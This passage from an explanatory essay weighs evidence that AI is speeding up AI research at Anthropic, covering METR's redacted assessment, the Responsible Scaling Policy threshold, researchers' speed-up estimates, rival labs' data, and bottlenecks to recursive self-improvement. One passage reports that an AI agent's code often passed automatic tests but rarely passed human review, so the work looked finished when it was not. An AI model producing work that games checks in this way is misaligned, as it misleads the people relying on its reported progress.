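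Part of the apparent acceleration could be a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run than earlier Claude models, and such a run can lift one model well above the trend without making later models improve any faster. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, landed back on the old trend, which fits this explanation. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Toby Ord allowed for a jump of this kind and found that the remaining progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and their successors then do it better.)

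The scores of unreleased models are evidence against a single jump as the full explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one jump at Mythos could explain the public models' scores, but that the scores of later internal models keep rising too quickly for that. LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) re-plotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. The commenter also noted that two of the added points share dates with public models and may be versions of them, in which case they provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

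Anthropic's published estimates had been rising before METR reported. The company gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes the newer, unreleased models.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
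|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| METR, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic, with Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Ord, allowing for one jump | About 1.4 times |
| dprkay, one jump and then a steeper slope | 1.63 times |

Every estimate is above 1, and most lie between 1.4 and 1.9. The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is much stronger than the evidence that its speed has doubled.

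The figure for all developers also raises doubt about Anthropic's starting point. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best public score had already risen by 90% in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models arrived. If Anthropic was slower than its rivals to benefit from the new methods, some of its later acceleration was catching up. AI systems could do very little AI research at the time of the 2024 speed-up, so progress can accelerate largely for other reasons.

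METR says the estimate might be too high, partly because progress in the early period was unusually slow. The index also consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, on which AI improves fastest, and AI already scores near the maximum on many of those tests. But the index may sometimes understate progress. 80,000 Hours notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests are not rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

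### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase in Anthropic's rate of progress, but it stresses that the figure is very uncertain. If that rate has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the rate would be about 1.18, so AI makes Anthropic's present progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, METR's lower and upper figures of 1.3 and 3 for the present rate would mean that AI makes progress about 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast.

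On these figures, machine intelligence passes the feedback test, since progress in AI is substantially speeding up further progress. The 80% figure is the weakest part of the evidence for this conclusion.

METR reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other causes. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not produce the acceleration, though one unusually large training run could still have raised a single model's performance, as Ord suggests. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. However, one researcher at the company told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

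The timing is weak evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Progress sped up in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, but METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in that acceleration. METR claims that AI's contribution grew afterwards and kept the pace high.

AI can plausibly speed up a project without having any of the best ideas, because it greatly reduces the time needed to test them. Researchers said that putting an idea into code used to take a day or two, so people skipped experiments that seemed unlikely to work. Now they hand many ideas to Claude and keep the few that succeed. One researcher said that this alone had led the company to very promising directions.

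People still direct nearly all of this work. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though staff described "signs of life" that suggest it could do so soon. Anthropic's own figures show that Claude did almost none of the company's research work from beginning to end at the start of 2026, and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. The human share would shrink like this in the early stage of an intelligence explosion, but Claude may well be doing the easiest quarter of the work.

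### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could reveal that material was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it, but not what the material contained. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing parts include important intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast the company's algorithms are improving, and details of its bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

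The redactions weaken the explanation for faster progress more than the finding itself. The scores of released models are public, and Karthik Tadepalli, whose estimates of the returns to AI research appeared earlier in 2026, tried to check METR's result against public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure in the same way because METR's main reasons for it are redacted.

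The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answered Ord's objection by saying that the index scores were not METR's main reason for believing in a doubling, only the part of its analysis that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is a fair defence of METR, but it means the case for a doubling would rest mainly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, and METR says researchers at both were unsure how to interpret much of it.

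Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are credible, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it financial reasons to control what people learn about how fast it is developing AI.

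There are smaller reasons for caution too. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also notes that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Even so, METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic over the company's own safety threshold.

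### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for research that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

- Anthropic observes, or expects, overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
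- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all its internal AI development before it reaches that point. The threshold does not require AI to work without people. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected that an earlier Anthropic report had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

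Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, a private version that METR also read was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also called an overall speed-up of more than two times plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

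The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in the summer was a matter of judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

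Just before METR's two reports, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, within days of the reports, it filed an amendment declaring the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, states that this model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain.

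Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. The declaration therefore adds little to the measurements, beyond showing that the people with the most complete data expect at least a doubling. McCandlish had said on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed in the coming weeks, along with new safety and security measures.

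### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has roughly doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts, estimated the researchers' speedup by working backwards from the doubling.

The calculation starts by dividing progress into two sources. One is training compute, *C*. The other is the improvements that Anthropic has called compute multipliers, meaning changes to the software that give the same capability as multiplying the training compute by some factor. If *M* is the combined effect of all these multipliers, then a model's effective compute, *E*, is:

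E = C × M

Effective compute is compute times the multipliers, so their doublings add. Suppose each used to double once a year, so that effective compute doubled twice. For progress to run twice as fast, effective compute must double four times a year. METR found no faster growth in training compute, so compute still supplies only one of those doublings and the multipliers must supply the other three, growing three times as fast as before. If software had originally contributed twice as many doublings as compute, it would have to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range was 2.5 to 3, which she widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

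The second step goes from the multipliers to the people who find them. Researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. Cotra assumed that research labour, *L*, and compute for experiments, *K*, matter equally, using a standard formula from economics:

rate of finding multipliers = constant × L^0.5 × K^0.5

With no extra compute for experiments, doubling the rate of AI research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

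Finally, Cotra allowed for ideas getting harder to find. After a year at double speed, Anthropic's researchers face problems they would otherwise have reached a year later, with more staff. AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, so Cotra raised the estimate to about 10. This last step is a judgment, and she says that substantially more or less is plausible.

Cotra's tenfold figure describes research progressing as if each researcher did everything ten times faster, including reading, talking and thinking. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, because ten people do not usually get ten times as much valuable work done as one.

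The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The table shows the results of applying the first two steps to METR's whole range and to the lower estimates of 1.4, without the final adjustment for harder problems. In each range, the lower value assumes that software used to contribute twice as much as compute, and the higher value assumes equal contributions.

| Overall progress compared with before | Growth of compute multipliers | Speed-up in labour |
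|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

If Ord's reading of the scores is right, Anthropic's researchers may be working about three times as fast, which would be remarkable but much less startling than ten times. The estimate depends just as much on giving labour and compute equal weight. If labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, speeding up the multipliers 2 to 3 times would take only 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour. If it were 0.3, it would take 10 to 39 times. A requirement that high would be a reason to doubt that AI had caused the whole doubling, since researchers would surely notice if they were working 39 times as fast.

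The calculation also assumes that each point gained on the index represents the same percentage gain in effective compute. If the newest models needed a smaller percentage gain for each point, perhaps because Anthropic trained them more heavily on tasks like those in the tests, then effective compute grew less than twice as fast and the labour estimate should be lower.

Not long before, even a much smaller speed-up of this kind seemed implausible to some researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers whether AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. Its author thought this very unlikely at the time, and would have expected powerful AI much sooner if it were true.

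### What people report about their own speed

Anthropic's staff believe they have sped up even more than Cotra calculated. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the company's most capable internal model in October reported working, on average, about 12 times as fast as they would without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

A twelvefold gain in labour is consistent with a doubling of overall progress. By Cotra's formula, 12 times the labour lets researchers find compute multipliers about 3.5 times as fast. If software and compute previously contributed equally, overall progress becomes about 2.2 times as fast, without accounting for harder problems. Cotra noted that her estimate of 10 matched the polls well.

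The match is weak support because the polls are poor evidence. Employees voted with emoji reactions and put little effort into their answers. METR treated the results as very weak evidence, partly because a person can do their own work faster without the company speeding up by the same amount. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result. In May, METR had raised similar problems with an earlier Anthropic survey, including its small sample, how it framed the questions and how hard it is for people to judge such effects accurately. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

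METR's concern about accuracy comes partly from its own research. In a trial in early 2025, it asked 16 experienced developers to do 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with AI. Anthropic later reported that heavy users estimated their own gain at a median of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times. *wunan's Shortform* cited the trial as a reason to think these estimates were inflated.

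Follow-up work suggested one reason why AI had looked more helpful than it was. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), an AI agent was given some of the trial's tasks, and its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. Someone who sees the tests pass may think the work is nearly done when much of it remains.

The trial no longer shows how much AI helps, because it tested models from early 2025, whose time horizons were about an hour, and only on projects that the developers already knew extremely well. According to Feedbagel's *METR Research Shows Frontier AI Task-Completion Capabilities Doubling Every Few Months*, METR began collecting new data in August 2025 but found that they gave an unreliable signal, and it is changing the experiment. Such experiments get harder to run as AI improves, because they require people to do some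 of their work without AI, and those who depend on it most are the least likely to agree. The trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, so a reported twelvefold gain might be fourfold.

The Tom's Hardware story *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer now adds eight times as much code per quarter as between 2021 and 2025. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. In one of the company's internal tests, each new model is given training code to speed up. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Such a large gain on one kind of task, alongside at most a doubling of overall progress, suggests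 that other factors do most to limit AI research.

### The evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Data from Anthropic's two main rivals suggest that AI's contribution is smaller. Naam calculates that models at OpenAI reach 80% success only on real tasks of about 16 minutes. OpenAI itself reports 46% success on research tasks of two to four hours.

These rates measure how often AI completes a task, but a rough calculation can turn them into estimates of time saved. Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes explaining a three-hour task to an AI system and checking the result, and has to do the task by hand half the time. The task then takes an average of 20 minutes plus half of three hours, or 110 minutes, which makes the researcher about 1.6 times as fast. On a 16-minute task with two minutes of checking and 80% success, the average is about five minutes, which is about three times as fast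 but still not close to a tenfold speedup.

Researchers could gain more than this suggests, because they can repair a failed attempt instead of starting again, run several attempts at once, or test ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time to test. Anthropic's unreleased models may also be better than the ones OpenAI measured. Still, OpenAI's figures are more consistent with a twofold or threefold labour speed-up than with a tenfold one, and therefore with the lower estimates of Anthropic's acceleration. Naam points out that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody can yet compare the two companies directly.

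OpenAI expects the human share to fall much further. According to the Indian Express, the company says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028.

Google DeepMind's evidence is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's, because it comes from a similar measure. In October 2026, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

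Both companies could be right about themselves. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in research, or may have been catching up from a slow start, which would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. The indexes may also contain different tests. But Google DeepMind's report does contradict the idea that AI must speed up research wherever it writes most of the code. AI research needs more than code, and the time engineers save on coding may go into reviewing what the AI wrote or waiting for experiments.

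Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Its AI systems may have become more useful over those weeks, when the company released several models. Or he may have meant only that AI helps to build its successors, which was already true in October, when the measured rate of progress had not changed. His remark was about a cause of progress and included no figure to compare with the rate measured in the October report. The scores of Google DeepMind's newest models on its own index would show whether the steady trend has broken.

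## Whether the speed-up in AI research can sustain itself

AI could double the pace of AI research without starting an intelligence explosion. If each better model gives researchers a smaller boost than the last, progress will settle at a new rate or slow down again. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore counts self-improvement as recursive only if each system in a sequence helps to build a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Progress can speed up without meeting that condition, because more researchers working in parallel can outweigh the rising effort that each improvement takes.

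*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a stricter test, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration. AI systems must be able to keep speeding up progress even if human staff, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled does not show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, because the company's compute was still growing.

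### The case that the speed-up compounds

Cotra argues that a doubled pace of AI research could soon become much faster, because better models help researchers build even better ones sooner. If Anthropic's researchers now do in a month what used to take them a year, she expects further automation to let them do it in even less time. She says that a "naive extrapolation" of this compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

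A simple calculation gives a similar date. Anthropic's employees reported working about six times as fast with Claude Mythos 5 and 12 times as fast with a newer model a few months later. Suppose that doubling took four months, and that each further capability gain of the same size doubles their speed again. Suppose also that labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding compute multipliers, and that multipliers and training compute previously contributed equally to progress.

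| Researchers' speed | Overall progress compared with before | Time until researchers' speed doubles again |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.7 times | 4 months |
| 12 times | 2.2 times | 3.1 months |
| 24 times | 2.9 times | 2.3 months |
| 48 times | 4.0 times | 1.7 months |
| 96 times | 5.4 times | All further doublings take 4.4 months together |

Starting from a 12-fold speed-up, the series would finish in about 11.5 months. If the first doubling took six months instead of four, it would finish in 17 months. But the speeds come from informal polls, and the calculation leaves out generation time and the fact that ideas get harder to find.

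Other writers give similar dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

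Recent forecasts have tended to be too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's best estimate is about 2 times. This is a reason to take forecasts of fast progress seriously, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will compound.

### The case that it fades

Ramez Naam agrees that AI already helps improve AI, and he expects it to do so autonomously at some point. But he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks that even fully autonomous research would face diminishing returns, and that runaway improvement would probably require a major conceptual breakthrough.

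Part of his evidence is that models are not yet reliable enough to work alone. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed 86% of its research tasks that take under 15 minutes. At that rate, a system would complete ten such tasks in a row only 22% of the time, unless it noticed its failures and tried again. This is good evidence against full automation today, but weaker evidence against a strong loop, since Anthropic's speed-up has come mainly from AI that assists people.

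Developers could try to strengthen the loop by running many more copies of their models. But Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents solve many problems faster but often help very little on harder ones. In the research equation, this corresponds to a low λ, meaning that extra researchers working in parallel add little progress. If he is right, this seriously weakens the usual argument that cheaper AI speeds up research by supplying more AI researchers.

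Naam says he has less experimental data on this than he would like. The introduction to his essay mentions a possible counterexample, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many people attribute that result to a large group of agents working in parallel. It suggests that large groups can sometimes solve very hard problems, though one success cannot show how quickly the gains diminish.

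### How strong the loop would have to be

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contains a calculation of the same kind as Naam's, with a less pessimistic result. It has three steps:

1. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points.
2. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has taken about one doubling of effort.
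3. For the loop to sustain itself, a model that scores 4.5 points higher must therefore double research effort. This is about 15% more effort per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, AI went from having no clear effect on engineers' speed to making them, by their own estimate, about four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is one doubling every eight points, or about 9% per point. On these figures, the loop would have to be 1.8 times stronger for the speed-up to sustain itself.

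That shortfall is far smaller than Naam's 5 to 10 times, but less favourable inputs give one in his range. If engineers were really only twice as fast, and labour accounts for half of research effort, effort rose by half a doubling in 16 points, and the loop would have to be about seven times stronger.

The answer also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the paper lists several estimates of that rate. In the table, the speed-up stays fourfold and research effort is assumed to have tripled each year.

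| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small training runs) | 4.8 times |
| 2.5 times (the largest training runs) | 2.1 times |
| 3 times | 1.8 times |
| 3.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | Already strong enough |

METR's November findings came after both calculations and could change the figure for researchers' speed. Both cases below assume that labour still accounts for half of research effort. If researchers are ten times as fast, as Cotra estimates, the newest models would have to score about 37 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the loop to be five times too weak. Opus 4.8's lead is less than half that, so Naam's range would look too pessimistic. If researchers are only three times as fast, as Toby Ord's reading of the scores implies, a lead of 18 points would be enough to make the loop that weak, and Naam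 could still be right.

These are averages since early 2025, and the paper notes that the return from better models has been rising. Reported speed doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's newer internal model. The latest gain in labour passed the threshold if the two models are fewer than 4.5 points apart. If labour accounts for only half of research effort, they would have to be no more than a little over two points apart. Both calculations depend on the staff polls.

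Two of the paper's contributors wrote in a research note published by METR (2026) that the acceleration could fade for several reasons. They did not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Compute for experiments

AI can propose ideas much faster than a company can test them if each test occupies thousands of chips. Whether this stops the acceleration depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this kind of substitution with the formula:

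Y = (aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- *Y* is research output.
- *L* is research labour, from people and AI together.
- *K* is compute for experiments.
- *a* is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1.
- ρ (rho) measures how easily labour and compute replace each other.

If ρ is below zero, even unlimited labour cannot raise output above (1−*a*)^(1/ρ) × K. For example, if *a* is 0.5, ρ is −1, and labour and compute both start at 1, output starts at 1 and cannot exceed 2. When ρ is exactly zero, the formula becomes the one Cotra used, which has no ceiling.

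Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). Below 1, labour and compute are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can do. Above 1, they are substitutes. With the same starting values and compute fixed, output would change as follows:

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
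| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 (ρ = 0) | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No ceiling |

The top and bottom rows correspond to the two estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how much compute the companies used per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages. In their basic model, σ was 2.58. In a second model, which counts experiments close to the size of the leading models, it was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

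The two estimates disagree because they measure different inputs. The price of a unit of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they were substituting it for labour. But leading models also grew, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that labour could not replace experiments.

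Whitfill and Wu also had very poor data on how much compute went into experiments, and assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. The error matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, the second one badly.

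In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It probably would not have done this unless it found AI labour very useful. But the figure does not settle whether the speed-up can sustain itself, because running AI also uses compute, which leaves less for experiments unless total compute grows.

METR's results are some evidence against a very low ceiling. If AI has made Anthropic find compute multipliers 2.5 to 3 times as fast, without extra compute for experiments, a ceiling of 2 is too low. The ceiling could still be 4, which the formula gives when ρ is −0.5, and the speed-up would then already be more than halfway to it.

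ETV Bharat reports that METR saw no convincing evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would become a significant bottleneck within 12 months. But according to Infobae, METR's view changed several times during the assessment, and it has no confidence in this conclusion.

### Chips, electricity and money

Developers can relieve a shortage of compute by building more of it. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* describes three ways AI could improve AI: writing better software, designing better chips, and working with robots to produce more chips. It gives roughly a 50% chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress. Software matters most for a sudden runaway because developers can install improvements on chips they already own.

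But software progress may depend on a growing supply of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which capability is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency above the level of compute adds nothing. With ten units of compute, efficiency stops helping once it reaches ten, so capability cannot exceed 100. The real relationship is probably less rigid, but algorithms seem to have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. If so, estimates of algorithmic progress based on years when compute grew rapidly will overstate how fast software could improve on a fixed stock of chips.

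The world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, but data centres need land, electricity and local consent. The same paper cites a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers have cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. These cancellations can delay growth in computing capacity but have not stopped it.

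Money is a distant but firm limit on the speed-up. If spending on AI equalled 1% of the world economy and tripled each year, it would exceed the whole economy in less than five years. Growth like that can continue only if AI greatly enlarges the economy or compute becomes much cheaper.

AI may pay for some of its own growth. The leading companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, saw signs in 2026 that it was growing even faster. But most of the companies' money comes from outside investors, so a loss of confidence could cut research spending before any technical limit did. In early November, Anthropic was planning what could be the largest initial public offering ever. A company that can raise that much money could pay for a brief runaway speed-up in research, even if nobody could afford to sustain it for long.

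### Training data and results that are hard to check

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Beren Millidge, who argues that most of the progress credited to algorithms really comes from better data. Filtering the text used for early training seems to bring a one-time gain. But developers also need tasks for models to practise on, and AI could help design those. Other researchers cited in the paper found that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely.

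The data problem is smallest where a computer can check the answer. Naam expects superhuman AI in formal mathematics and parts of coding, because machines can generate unlimited practice material and mark it almost perfectly. Reliable practice material is much harder to produce for judging which research direction will matter in two years.

Some parts of AI research are easier to speed up than others, so AI could accelerate the easy parts, and then progress could stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. The paper calls such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

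There is some evidence that AI is improving at the harder part too. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Choosing the next step well is an important part of research judgment, though easier than setting the direction of a whole programme.

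An acceleration might also stay narrow. Models could become far better at improving algorithms, proving theorems and writing software while improving only slowly at other work. This would satisfy the mathematical condition for runaway improvement in algorithms without producing superintelligence. The paper's contributors think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system might discover a way of learning that helps in every field.

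### Training time and physical experiments

Researchers cannot learn everything about a new model until they have trained it. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) list training time as a possible bottleneck. Training time is part of what Ord calls the generation time.

Anthropic's recent training runs do not suggest that this limit is close. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training one internal model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. If a generation takes six weeks, eight or nine fit in a year. That is enough for very large changes if each generation brings a large gain, but the pace could not keep increasing unless the cycle got shorter.

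AI research happens mostly on computers, so slow physical experiments, such as drug trials, would do less to prevent a runaway speed-up in AI software from starting than to delay its effects on the rest of the world.

### Calls to slow down

People could also decide to stop the acceleration. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". ETV Bharat reports that he wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. In the essay, he also named AI's growing ability to build its successors as the main force behind recent advances.

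OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the AI developer SpaceXAI supported his call for a voluntary global slowdown, according to The Indian Express. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, and President Donald Trump disagreed. Nvidia sells the chips that faster development requires, so Huang has a commercial reason to object. Trump's opposition matters more, because a voluntary slowdown requires each company to trust its rivals, while a government could make all of them comply.

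The clearest result so far is more outside scrutiny. Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside the leading companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported giving them the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has since described such evaluators as part of its "commitment to pacing the frontier". Evaluators can reveal how fast a company is moving, but they slow it down only if someone acts on what they find.

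Some of the companies that supported the call released new models in the following weeks, but they had probably begun developing those models earlier, so the releases do not prove that they ignored it. METR's assessment cannot establish whether the companies have slowed down either, because it ended less than seven weeks after Amodei's essay and most of the progress it measured came before. The scores of models that the companies began training after September 12 would be better evidence.

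## Weighing the four trends together

Only machine intelligence has a strong feedback loop, but the other three trends could still add to the case for a Singularity. The table compares all four on speed and the two kinds of feedback.

| Trend | Speed of progress | Feedback on itself | Feedback on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosthetics | The number of neurons an interface can record doubles about every seven years | Weak: users' data improve the decoders | None measured |
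| MOOCs | New learners on Harvard and MIT's edX courses halved after 2015–16 | Very weak: each new student starts from the beginning | Perhaps a one-time gain of 5% in research speed, on generous assumptions |
| Autonomous vehicles | Time horizons in driving double about every 20 months | Real, but harder to sustain as failures become rare | None measured |
| Machine intelligence | Time horizons in software double about every 3.6 months | Strong at Anthropic, where progress is roughly 1.4 to 2 times as fast as before; Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in October | The same loop, because the technology is AI |

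Only the speeds for driving and software are comparable, because they use the same unit. Speed matters less than the last column, since a technology can improve quickly for decades without making runaway progress in AI any more likely.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change someone's mind. It is easiest to use with odds. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a runaway improvement in AI will begin within the next twenty years, and let *E* be something people have observed. Then:

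P(H given E) / P(not H given E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E given H) / P(E given not H)

The left side is the odds on the hypothesis after the observation. It equals the odds before the observation times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in five, or 20%.

A trend is evidence for a Singularity only if it is more likely in a world heading for one than in a world that is not. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the trend. One would expect online courses even if no Singularity were coming, because they need little more than video and the internet. One would probably expect driverless taxis too, because well-funded engineers can build one over twenty years without any machine improving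 itself. If the taxis had a 60% chance of existing by now in a world heading for a Singularity, and a 50% chance in a world that was not, their likelihood ratio would be 1.2.

AI that speeds up AI research is stronger evidence of a coming Singularity, because an intelligence explosion could hardly begin without it. But the speed-up could appear and then fade. If it had a 90% chance of appearing by now with a Singularity on the way and a 30% chance otherwise, seeing it would triple the odds that one is coming.

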